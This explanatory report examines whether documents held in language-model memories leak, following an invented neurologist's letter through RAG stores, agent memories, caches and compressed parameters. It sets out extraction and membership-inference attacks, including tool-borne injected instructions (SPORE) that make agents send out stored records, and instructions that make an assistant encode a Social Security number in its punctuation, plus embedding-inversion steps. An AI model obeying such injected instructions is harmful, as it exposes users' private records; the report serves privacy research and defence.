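# Privacy of user documents in language-model memory, and whether compressing them into learned parameters prevents leaks

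## What is a language-model memory, and what counts as a leak?

A language-model memory is a store that a chatbot or other language-model system keeps outside the current conversation and uses when it writes later answers. It may hold documents that users uploaded, transcripts of past chats, or notes that the system wrote about its users. Researchers often call such a store a memory bank. People give these systems contracts, medical letters and private correspondence, and a memory bank can leak them. One proposed remedy is to compress each document into a small set of learned parameters, which are numbers that make a model answer as if it had read the document, and then delete the original text.

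People who call a compressed memory private may mean that it contains no readable text, that an attacker would find the text hard to recover, or that a mathematical guarantee limits what anyone could learn from it. Opening the file shows whether it contains readable text, and a guarantee requires a proof. Attempted attacks give evidence about how hard the text is to recover, but only for the attacks tried.

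### Tokens, context windows and frozen models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. From the tokens it has so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the system picks one, appends it and repeats the step. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers set by training. Once the developer stops changing the parameters, the model is frozen. Most assistants run on a frozen model, so what a user types does not change the parameters used for later answers.

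A language model's context window is all the text it can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the large body of text used in training. Within a conversation, the system sends all the earlier messages through the model again at every turn. A new conversation starts empty, and because the model's parameters don't change between conversations, anything that carries over has to come from a store outside the model.

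Anthropic's current Claude language models have context windows of up to a million tokens, enough for nearly 1,900 letters of 400 words. A system could in principle put a whole archive into the window each time. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, and longer inputs cost more to process. A memory bank therefore usually comes with a way to select the few items relevant to the question.

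### One letter in a retrieval system

Suppose that on 14 March 2026 a neurologist writes a letter of about 400 words (roughly 530 tokens) to a family doctor about a patient, Ines Calloway. The neurologist gives a diagnosis of temporal lobe epilepsy, describes two recent seizures and a change of medication, and asks the practice to ring Ms Calloway on 202-555-0143. The patient, the letter and the number are invented, and they serve as the example throughout. The clinic keeps its letters in a system that staff can question in ordinary language.

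Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds stored passages relevant to a question and adds their text to the model's input. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

The system indexes the clinic letter when it arrives. It cleans the file and splits it into chunks. According to OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a chunk has at most 800 tokens by default and shares 400 of them with its neighbour. The letter fits into a single chunk, which holds the name, diagnosis and phone number together. In a longer document, most passages would appear in two chunks, so anyone removing a sentence later would have to find both copies. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists.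 The file-search tool that OpenAI documented in May 2026 used 256 numbers for each chunk. A database stores each embedding with its chunk.

Months later a nurse asks which epilepsy patients changed medication in the spring. The system computes an embedding of the question, compares it with the stored embeddings and takes the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write this step as a retriever R that maps a question q and a knowledge base D to a small set of documents:

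R(q, D) → D_q = {d₁, …, d_k}

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. OpenAI's tool ran a keyword search alongside the embedding comparison and reordered the combined results before passing them on.

The system then joins the retrieved text to the question to form an augmented query q′ = (q, D_q), from which the frozen model G generates the answer y = G(q′). The model was not trained on the letter and receives its text only as input for this answer. The nurse asked about medication, but the input contains the whole chunk, including the phone number, and nothing in the basic design keeps the number out of the answer. Attackers have exploited this by asking the model to repeat its input.

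In ordinary RAG, the store must hold the original text chunks as well as their embeddings, because the model needs words to read. The store is often called a vector database, which suggests that it holds only numbers. Bodea and colleagues note a widespread belief that embeddings obscure the data, and they found no work on protecting the original chunks.

The system also makes copies of the letter as it runs. Bodea and colleagues locate leaks in the source documents, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answers and the users' own prompts. If the clinic logs the nurse's question and the reply, the log contains part of the letter, and deleting the letter from the index doesn't remove that copy.

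### Six ways to store the letter

RAG in its plain form keeps text and embeddings. Other designs keep something else, or keep it in addition:

- Full text is the letter's 400 words as the neurologist wrote them, whole or in chunks.
- An embedding is one list of numbers, of the same length for a short note as for a full page, that places the letter near texts of similar meaning.
- A summary is a shorter text that a model writes from the letter, such as "Calloway: epilepsy, medication changed March 2026".
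- A KV cache holds the keys and values, vectors that a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) computes for each token of the letter and keeps so that it need not process the letter again.
- A learned prefix is a set of vectors that the system places before the model's input, or in its KV cache, to stand in for the letter, and that correspond to no readable words.
- A LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small addition to a frozen model, the product of two thin matrices added to a weight matrix, which can change the model's answers as though it had read the letter.

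A learned prefix or adapter that replaces a document is a parametric memory. A system can create one by training the prefix or adapter on the document, or by running a second network that reads the document and outputs the parameters in a single pass.

Four of the six forms are numbers that no person could read, but they differ enormously in what information they carry. The KV cache shows that numbers a person can't read can still reveal a document's contents. OpenAI correctly states in its developer documentation that its prompt cache stores key-value tensors (arrays of numbers), "not the tokens themselves". But the cache lets the model continue exactly as if it had just processed the letter, so the model can answer questions about Ms Calloway from those arrays. Anyone who has both the cache and the model therefore has something close to the letter. Such caches may be deleted within minutes,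 but Microsoft offers customers of its Azure cloud an extended setting that keeps them for up to 24 hours.

### What current assistants keep

The memories of widely used assistants consist largely of text. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The newer version of its memory continually updates a broad summary of the user's circumstances. The summary users can inspect is high-level and may omit things ChatGPT can still use. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

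OpenAI tells ChatGPT for Healthcare customers not to enter protected health information when using the product's newer memory. This memory is off by default and isn't covered by the business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law requires when a company handles patient data for a provider.

Claude keeps a list of short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, these files leave out health, religion, politics and similar subjects, but users can turn that restriction off. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate function for paid plans that searches past chats using RAG. If the family doctor pastes the letter into an ordinary chat, the default filter should keep the diagnosis out of the topic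 files, but the chat stays in the history, where a search can find it. Topic files remain after the chats they came from are gone, unless the user deletes them separately or an organization's retention period removes them.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini uses past chats to generate personalised insights. When memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from those chats. Eligible users can view and edit a memory summary. None of the three companies describes storing a user's documents as adapters or learned prefixes, so the experiments on parametric memory concern a technique that these products, as documented, do not use.

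### Who might obtain the letter

A form of storage can stop one attacker and do nothing about another, so it helps to fix what each of them holds.

A person who can only ask questions is in the weakest position to extract information. A temporary receptionist at the clinic, for example, might have access to the assistant but not to the patient files. Arzanipour and colleagues call such a person a black-box adversary, meaning someone who can send queries and see outputs but has no access to the parameters or embeddings. This person can still ask many questions and refine them based on the answers.

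Another customer of the same system can also ask questions, but through an account that should have no connection with the clinic. Information could leak through anything the two accounts share, such as an index, a log or a cache. Bodea and colleagues describe how one user's question could retrieve another user's stored prompts or responses. Providers try to prevent this by keeping accounts separate. Microsoft, for instance, does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions.

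Many assistants now work as agents, meaning the model calls other software to carry out a task. An outside tool, such as a booking service that arranges Ms Calloway's next appointment, receives whatever the agent sends it, without needing to attack anything. Google's notice says that Gemini shares the information needed for a task, which can include information the user finds sensitive, with third parties that handle it under their own policies. Deleting the activity in Gemini does not delete their copies.

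Someone who steals the stored files has the memory bank itself, whether it holds chunks, embeddings, caches or adapters. Bodea and colleagues point out that weak authentication or a wrong permission setting on the database can allow such a theft. The thief can then work on the files for months without sending the clinic's system any queries that might raise suspicion. If the thief also has the model that goes with the files, Arzanipour and colleagues call the access white-box. The form of storage matters most against a thief, because stolen text can be read as it is.

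The provider runs the system and receives the letter before it is compressed. Compression on the provider's own servers cannot hide the letter from the provider, because software there has to read the letter to compress it. At most, compression can shorten the time the text exists. Staff may also see the text. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic encrypts memory entries at rest, which helps against someone who steals a disk but gives limited protection against the provider, because search needs readable content. Companies on its Enterprise plan that manage their own encryption keys therefore cannot use chat search.

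An attacker's prior knowledge matters in all five. Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers by this knowledge as well as by their access. A receptionist who knows Ms Calloway's name can ask about her letter directly instead of trying questions until one turns something up.

### Verbatim leakage, factual leakage and membership inference

Verbatim leakage is the word-for-word recovery of stored text. Arzanipour and colleagues say it occurs when a sensitive passage s from the knowledge base appears inside the response y, written s ⊆ y. If the assistant prints "202-555-0143", the letter has leaked in this sense. Exact matching would count an answer with one digit missing as safe, even though it leaves only ten possible numbers. Arzanipour and colleagues therefore also count an attack as successful when the similarity between the response and a retrieved document reaches a threshold τ. The measured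 leakage rate then depends on the choice of τ.

Factual leakage is the recovery of a document's information in any wording. "Ms Calloway has been having seizures and is on a new drug" may share no phrase with the letter, so a test that looks for copied passages would miss it. This could be worse for the patient than a leak of copied text, since disclosing a diagnosis is harmful however it is worded.

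Factual leakage is also harder to measure, because some facts can be guessed. Anyone who knows that Ms Calloway sees a neurologist and takes an anti-seizure drug might guess that she has epilepsy, so an experiment needs to establish how often an attacker would be right without access to the memory. Her phone number is much harder to guess, because ten digits allow ten billion combinations. An attacker who produces the right one without having seen it elsewhere almost certainly got it from the memory. For this reason, researchers often plant invented numbers of this kind, called canaries, in test data.

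Membership inference asks for less: whether a given document is in the store at all. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin b and, depending on the result, picks a document d* from inside the knowledge base or from outside it. The attacker sends a question, receives the answer together with d*, and guesses which way the coin fell. The system protects membership if, for every d* and every efficient attacker,

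| Pr[guess = b] − ½ | ≤ δ

for a negligibly small δ, so that nobody does appreciably better than tossing a coin of their own.

Membership inference can reveal private information even to an attacker who already has the letter. Suppose an insurer has a copy and wants to know whether it belongs to the records of a particular drug trial. If it does, the insurer learns that Ms Calloway takes part in the trial, which the letter may not mention. Membership inference reveals whether the letter is in the store, and a system can leak that without repeating a word of any document.

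### The 2024 proposal to compress documents for privacy

*Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts* (Tack, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that compression might protect documents, though its system, MAC, was designed to keep a frozen model up to date without retraining it. One network turns each new document into a learned prefix, a memory bank stores the prefixes, and another network combines them into a single prefix suited to the question.

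Tack and colleagues discuss privacy in the paper's closing paragraph on societal impact. They mention concerns about saving users' documents and suggest that later work could, instead of saving raw text, "learn to amortize the context documents to prevent the document's privacy leakage". To amortize here means to train a network once so that it can then compress any document in one pass. They propose this as an extension of MAC and do not claim that MAC as built is private.

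Tack and colleagues fed the system 1,665 documents of up to 512 tokens, about the length of the clinic letter, and measured correct answers, forgetting, speed and computer memory use. They did not attack the memory bank or plant secrets in it, so the experiments did not test whether it leaks.

On questions about newspaper articles, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 with MAC alone had an F1 score of 23.90, where 100 would mean that every answer matched the correct one. With five articles retrieved by keyword search instead, it scored 71.83, and with both together, 74.89. The set-up with the highest score therefore kept the full text and all the risks of storing it. The prefixes scored low by themselves, so if Ms Calloway's phone number could not be recovered from one, the prefix might never have held it. In that case, the clinic could not look it up either.

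The other result concerns membership, meaning whether a given document is in the memory bank. Tack and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT2-Large, the first tenth of a document and measured how well it predicted the rest. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.91 for documents in the memory bank and 12.71 for documents it had not seen. An attacker trying to infer membership would look for such a gap. But this gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of documents, and averages do not show how often an attacker would guess right about a single document.

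## Can stored documents be drawn out by asking questions?

Researchers have repeatedly recovered stored documents through nothing more than a chat window, often word for word. An attacker who can only ask questions has to succeed at two things in a row. The retriever must select the private passage from the store, and the language model must then reproduce that passage in its answer. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, write such a question as the sum of two parts:

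q = {information} + {command}

The information part is text about the subject the attacker wants, which brings the question's embedding close to those of the wanted passages. The command part tells the model to output the material in its input. The clinic's receptionist could mention temporal lobe epilepsy to retrieve letters such as Ms Calloway's, and then ask for the source text instead of an answer. Basic RAG has no reliable way to mark the letters as material to use but not to show.

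The two parts of the question interfere with each other. The retriever computes a single embedding for the whole question, so a long command moves that embedding away from the subject. Zeng and colleagues found that their longest command retrieved fewer distinct passages, and that the model copied much less when the command was very short.

### Medical dialogues and emails in a RAG store

Zeng and colleagues built one store from about 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients on the website HealthCareMagic, and another from 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. For each question, the retriever passed two passages to the model. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all long outdated, with 250 questions per test. A question counted as successful if the answer contained at least 20 tokens, or about 15 words, copied from the store.

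Some questions used random web text as their subject, to draw out whatever the store held. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 115 of 250 such questions to the medical store and 116 of 250 to the email store produced copied text. Questions about particular diseases succeeded more often, in 183 of 250 cases, and yielded 148 extracts from dialogues about those diseases. The same model also output 205 pieces of personal information from the emails, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The developers of all three models had trained them to refuse harmful requests, but this did not prevent the copying.

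The attack worked without much tuning. Leakage stayed high when the embedding model or the randomness of the output changed. Giving the models up to four passages instead of one barely increased leakage in most tests, apparently because the models tended to copy from only one passage.

Among the defences Zeng and colleagues tried, using a second model to put the most relevant passages first (re-ranking) had almost no effect on leakage. Summarising the passages before passing them to the language model roughly halved the leakage from random questions but did little to reduce it from targeted ones.

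Zeng and colleagues also tried a relevance threshold, which lets the retriever return a passage only if its embedding is within a set distance of the question's. Ordinary RAG returns the closest passages however distant they are, so even a question made of random web text retrieves something. With a strict threshold, such a question retrieves nothing, and the model has no passage to copy. But a strict threshold also blocks passages that some legitimate questions need, and the system's performance fell as they tightened it. An attacker who knows what to ask for can still get past the threshold, because a question about epilepsy is equally close to Ms Calloway's letter whether the receptionist or the nurse asks it.

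Retrieval did reduce leaks of memorised training data. Zeng and colleagues sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, it produced 245 email addresses from that data. With retrieved passages in its input, it produced between two and four. But when the retrieved passages were themselves emails, the model output 65 phone numbers from the store, so text in the input had largely replaced text memorised in training as the source of leaks. The comparison is weak evidence for storing documents in parameters, because GPT-Neo had seen the Enron emails among a vast amount of other text, whereas an adapter made from one letter has only that letter to learn.

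Later work made the attacks more systematic. RAG-Thief uses each recovered chunk to generate text that might come before or after it, then searches for that text. Another attack, IKEA, moves from one concept to related ones. Defenses have also improved. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o sort incoming questions into natural ones and attempts to probe the hidden input. GPT-4o caught 92.8% of questions in the style of Zeng and colleagues while flagging very few ordinary ones. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught only 13.4%.

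### Other users' requests in an agent's memory

Agents often store past tasks as examples for new ones. Each record pairs a user's request with the agent's solution, and the request may contain private details. If a doctor asks an agent which drugs interact with Ms Calloway's new medication, the stored record includes both her name and her treatment.

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), researchers attacked two agents, both running on GPT-4o with 200 records in memory. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP shops on a simulated website. An agent may be unable to reply in free text. RAP, for instance, can only search and click. The attack, called MEXTRA, therefore includes an instruction to put the records somewhere the agent normally writes, such as a search field. With 30 prompts, and knowing only the agent's general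 purpose, the researchers extracted 50 requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. Without the instruction about where to put the records, they extracted only six from RAP.

Getting the agents to repeat their records was easier than getting the retriever to select different ones. On EHRAgent, 83% of the prompts drew out every record the retriever had selected, and on RAP 87% did. But thirty prompts to RAP, each bringing up three records, reached only 27 different records out of a possible 90. An attacker who had worked out how the agent compares texts could reach more records by spreading the prompts over different subjects. In a test with 50 prompts, this raised the number of different records that RAP's retriever selected from 35 to 84, though the agent did not repeat all of them.

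The researchers then varied the design of the memory:

- The method of comparison mattered a great deal. EHRAgent originally ranked records by edit distance, which counts how many single-character changes turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to embeddings, the number of extracted requests fell from 50 to 20. Switching RAP the other way raised the number from 26 to 46.
- Retrieving more records for each request consistently increased leakage, since one prompt can reveal only what the retriever has selected for it.
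- A larger memory lost more records in total but a smaller share of them. EHRAgent gave up 31 of 50 records and 59 of 500, so the share fell from 62% to 12%.
- The choice of embedding model had only a slight effect.

Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B reduced the number of stored items extracted from RAP to 17. This was partly because the agent worked poorly with Llama, completing only 8% of the shopping tasks, compared with about 40% with GPT-4o.

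These agents repeated nearly everything the retriever selected, whereas in Zeng and colleagues' medical test, GPT-3.5 Turbo received 331 different passages and copied from 106. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, found a similar difference when they measured several kinds of system under one protocol. For each attempt, they compared the items the system selected internally with the items an attacker could recover from its visible output. Agent memories leaked almost completely, while document retrieval leaked often but only partially. They also found that counting only exact matches missed information an attacker could use.

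### Separate stores and access checks

Both agents in the MEXTRA tests kept all users' requests in one memory, so one person's prompt could select another person's record. A separate store for each user prevents this. If D_u contains only the documents that user u may read, the system computes R(q, D_u) instead of R(q, D), and no wording of the question q can select a document outside D_u. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 all tie each long-term memory to a single user.

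Because the doctor and the nurse both need the letter, the clinic needs an access check rather than a separate store for each employee. The check identifies the user and excludes forbidden documents before the retriever ranks anything. Some designs instead retrieve first and tell the model to withhold what the user may not see. The letter is then already in the model's input, and it stays private only if the model follows that instruction while an attacker tries to override it. With a check before retrieval, the receptionist's answers are the same whether or not the letter exists, so the check also prevents membership inference.

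This holds only if the permissions are right and no shared log or cache exposes the text to other users. Bodea and colleagues warn that in many organisations staff can open every stored document, and they found few defences that consider what a particular user is entitled to know. Their survey scored each defence from 0 to 1, and access control for the vector database received 0.65 for relevance (how prominently papers discuss it) but only 0.17 for maturity. Research on RAG security has concentrated on other problems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.4% of the work it reviewed dealt with data poisoning, where an attacker plants text in the store, and 10.4% with privacy preservation.

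Access checks do not stop people with legitimate access, or software acting on their behalf, from copying out documents. A nurse who is allowed to read every letter, for example, can have the assistant copy them all out.

### Extraction through an outside tool

Gao and colleagues left the separation between users intact and attacked through a tool. Suppose the developer of the clinic's booking service is malicious. The agent treats each reply from the service as new input and searches the user's memory for anything related to it. The developer can therefore write replies that influence which records the agent looks up and induce it to include them in its next message to the service. The isolation check doesn't block this, because the agent is searching the right user's memory.

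Older extraction methods work poorly from this position, partly because the subject and the command conflict. The instruction that hijacks an agent is long, and when the attacker repeats it in every reply, the searches all tend to return the same few records. In the new attack, SPORE, the attacker gives the instruction only once. The instruction stays in the agent's record of the current conversation, so later replies can contain only subject matter. The attacker computes embeddings of the records recovered so far and chooses new subjects from regions of the embedding space not yet covered.

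In the main test, Gao and colleagues filled a memory with 200 records from the HealthCareMagic dialogues and used GPT-5-mini as the agent's model. Each search returned three records. SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records when the user's requests triggered 200 calls to the malicious tool, which the test treated as unlimited.

A real tool might be called far less often. In a second test, the attacker left an instruction in the conversation that made the agent contact the tool again during later, unrelated requests. One request that called the tool then yielded 14.0% of the records, and 20 such requests yielded 47.0%. In a third test, the attacker planted the instruction in the agent's long-term memory, where it remained available in new conversations. A single call to the tool, followed by 200 everyday questions, then yielded 76.5% of the records. Those questions were close in meaning to the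 planted text, which made the agent likely to retrieve it. Less similar questions yielded 42.0%.

An attentive user might notice that something was wrong during the attack, because only 61.5% of the user's requests received a proper answer in the main test. Gao and colleagues also tried SPORE on the agent-building platforms Dify and Coze, using their own test data, and extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. If the user logs in to the malicious tool through the agent, the tool's developer can also learn whose records they are.

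Gao and colleagues tested two defences in the main set-up. One was an output filter that used a language model to find and neutralise hidden instructions in the tool's replies. The other added rules to the agent's instructions that forbade it to send out private data. The table gives the percentage of the 200 records extracted by SPORE and by three older attacks, which Gao and colleagues had adapted to work through a tool.

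| Attack | No defence | Filter on tool replies | Rules for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORE | 80.0 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| RAG-Thief | 30.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| IKEA | 12.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| MEXTRA | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The rules were nearly sufficient against RAG-Thief, but SPORE still extracted about a third of the memory because its developers had optimised the wording of its instructions to get past such rules. Testing only against RAG-Thief would therefore have made the rules seem more effective than they were. Gao and colleagues propose extending access control to tools, so that the platform decides which categories of record each tool may receive. The booking service could then be told that Ms Calloway needs an appointment on Tuesday, but it could not obtain her diagnosis, whatever it wrote in its replies.

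### Finding out whether a document is in the store

The insurer who already has a copy of Ms Calloway's letter wants to know only whether a particular store contains it. Early attacks asked the system directly whether it held the document, or had it complete the document or fill in missing parts. These questions look unusual, and a GPT-4o detector built by Naseh and colleagues caught between 62.6% and 100% of them, depending on the attack.

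Naseh and colleagues therefore designed an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions. A language model reads the document the attacker already has and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that it answers, each preceded by a short description of the topic. A second model, with the document in front of it, produces the correct answers g₁ to g₃₀. The attacker sends the questions to the RAG system and receives the answers r₁ to r₃₀. If the document is in the store, the retriever should find it and most answers should be right. The score for n questions is

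S = (1/n) Σ ( 1[rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ · 1[rᵢ = "I don't know"] )

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The constant λ sets the penalty for an answer of "I don't know", which suggests more strongly than a wrong answer that the document is missing.

They tested this on three collections of scientific and medical texts, with 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each, and removed near-copies of the absent documents from the store. Across four language models, the AUC was between 0.927 and 0.995. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stored document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The attack cost less than two cents per document. The GPT-4o detector flagged 1.2% of the questions, and Lakera Guard flagged 5.0%.

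A high AUC can still leave an attacker unsure about a single document. On texts about COVID-19, with the small model Gemma 2 2B, the AUC was 0.954. But when Naseh and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of absent documents were wrongly classed as stored, the attack identified only 25.9% of the stored ones. With the texts and model most favourable to the attack, it identified 90.9% at the same error rate. These stricter figures are the relevant ones for the insurer, who cares about one letter and could harm the patient by being wrong.

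The attack is less accurate when the model can answer the questions without the document, as it often can with published science. A private letter might be easier to detect, because no model learned Ms Calloway's medication in training. But the clinic may hold several letters about her, and the others could supply the right answers even if this one were missing.

More recent attacks need fewer questions. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, replaced the yes-or-no questions with five open ones. They split each answer into separate claims and used a language-inference model to check which claims follow from the document. Their best AUC was 0.991, compared with 0.915 for Naseh and colleagues' method. The attack still worked when they rewrote the questions, re-ranked the passages or added noise to the output, as in differential privacy. With one model, Phi-4, the AUC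 stayed around 0.90 under all the defences they tried.

Input filters did not solve the problem either. A detector based on GPT-4 caught about 6% of these questions. Another, Mirabel, flags any question unusually similar to a single stored document. It caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88.1% of legitimate questions. These false alarms are hard to avoid because people who consult a document store usually ask about a particular document.

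An attack can sometimes succeed even when the attacker has only a paraphrase of the stored text. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) found this in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, where they attacked systems that retrieve worked examples for the model to imitate. A defence that combines answers from several prompts substantially weakened the stronger of their two attacks.

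### Memories that affect answers without appearing in them

The attacks so far recover information stated in an answer, but a memory can also alter an answer that never mentions it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), using a made-up user profile like those that assistants keep for personalisation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks with random subsets of 15 memories, such as health conditions and financial events, in its input. They then trained a small language model to judge from the finished text alone whether a particular memory had been in the input.

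This classifier detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. A language model that simply looked for mentions of the memories detected 8.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. When Fairoze and colleagues set the classifier to the same false-alarm rate, it detected 14.0%. In one example, the classifier rated a memory as more likely present than absent, although the text did not discuss the subject at all. The experiment covered only one profile, and a positive result at the first setting only doubles the odds that the memory was present, which is far from proof that someone is ill. But an outsider who receives many emails written by the same assistant could combine such hints.

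The effect was much stronger with short secret numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless output, such as lists of numbers of the same length, and trained a decoder to infer the secret, using answers the same model had given when it held known secrets. In the best configurations, the decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets from Opus.

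Fairoze and colleagues think that the models leaked the numbers by avoiding them. A model told to protect the number 47 tends to leave 47 out of its lists, and over many lists the gap becomes visible. For a secret of N digits they define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the model produces the secret among its N-digit numbers. A value of 0 means that the secret turns up as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that it never does. Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage, although this mostly reflected a gap between two models that leaked little and the rest. Changing the instructions gave more direct evidence. When Fairoze and colleagues replaced a brief request for secrecy with a long and emphatic policy, the share of digits they could recover from Opus rose from 5.4%, no better than guessing, to 64.3%.

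Ms Calloway's ten-digit phone number would be harder to recover this way. With eight-digit secrets, the attack recovered at most 41% of the digits, and requests for open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. The attacker also has to know how long the number is. Refusal training stopped all the direct requests, an improvement on the models of 2024, but the secret could still influence everything else the model wrote.

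An attacker can also create such a hidden signal on purpose. Fairoze and colleagues placed a nine-digit US Social Security number in a personal assistant's memory file and used injected instructions to make the assistant encode the digits in its punctuation. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had disclosed it in 350 direct requests. In all but one of its trials, Claude wrote the number out in full while working out the encoding, so a filter that scans answers for Social Security numbers would catch it. The filter would find nothing in Gemini's answers, which never contained the number as text.

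Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their output is almost the same whatever the secret is. This seems feasible for a four-digit code, because all 10,000 possibilities are known, but they do not know how to do it for arbitrary text such as a medical letter. The approach also conflicts with the purpose of a memory, which is to change the answers that depend on it. The same conflict applies to a learned prefix or an adapter, though they tested only memories held as text.

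### Exposures in deployed services

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot Chat, had a flaw of the kind these experiments exploit, known as CamoLeak. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as a case where injected instructions could expose text the assistant had retrieved. Ofonagoro (September 2026) reported a different problem in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, which gave attackers control of another person's session. Storing each user's documents separately offers little protection in such a case, because the system treats the attacker as the owner.

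Text can also leak before it reaches a memory. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including services for health and legal questions. Twenty-one of them sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which allows a tracker to link a conversation to a person. If the family doctor pasted the letter into one of those nine chatbots, a tracking company could receive it no matter how the chatbot stored it afterwards.

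The largest of these exposures came from an open cloud storage folder, which the news site Cybernews found in October 2026. The folder belonged to 302.ai, a service that offers access to many companies' AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. The files also included business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied them. Relevance thresholds, output filters and refusal training could not have helped, because anyone who found the folder could open the files without going through a model.

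## If only embeddings or cached model states are stolen, can the text be rebuilt?

Someone who copies an ordinary RAG store already has the text, because the store keeps the text chunks beside their embeddings. Inversion, which means reconstructing a text from numbers derived from it, matters when the numbers are stored apart from the text. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, give the example of a hosted vector database whose entries point to documents in separate storage with its own access controls. A backup may also include only the embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, mention organisations that keep embeddings without the text to hold less personal data. Inversion also matters for a KV cache, which contains no text.

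An embedding can hold all the information in a short text, even though nobody can read it directly. A 32-token passage takes about 530 bits to write down, while one common size of embedding, 1,536 numbers of 16 bits each, takes almost 25,000. A long document must lose some information, because the embedding has the same length whatever the text. The encoder, the model that computes the embeddings, gives similar texts similar embeddings, so an attacker can embed a guess and check how close it is to the stolen embedding.

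### Vec2text: guess, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues published the best-known inversion method, vec2text, in 2023. The attacker holds a stolen embedding e = φ(x), where φ is the encoder and x the unknown text, and can run the encoder on texts of their own. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. A network called the inverter reads e and writes a first guess, x⁽⁰⁾.
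2. The attacker runs the encoder on the current guess and obtains its embedding, ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾).
3. The attacker subtracts this from the stolen embedding. The difference e − ê⁽ᵗ⁾ indicates in which direction the guess is off.
4. A second network, the corrector, receives both embeddings, their difference and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guess stops getting closer or a set number of rounds is over.

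If the stolen embedding came from the sentence "Ines Calloway has temporal lobe epilepsy", the first guess might be about a different woman with a brain disease. Later rounds would bring the guess closer to the right name and diagnosis.

The correction rounds account for most of the method's success. Morris and colleagues tested it on 32-token passages, about 24 words each, with the open encoder GTR-base. The first guess had about two thirds of the tokens right but never matched the whole passage. After 50 rounds, 40.6% of the passages matched exactly. When the attacker also kept several candidate texts in each round (beam search), 92% matched exactly.

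Seputis and Langerak repeated this test with the original trained networks and recovered 94% exactly. They found that recovery depends heavily on passage length. With an OpenAI encoder of the time and passages of about 81 tokens, both the original work and the repetition recovered only 8% exactly, though most of the individual tokens were right. The networks also work best at the length they were trained for. One pair, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages.

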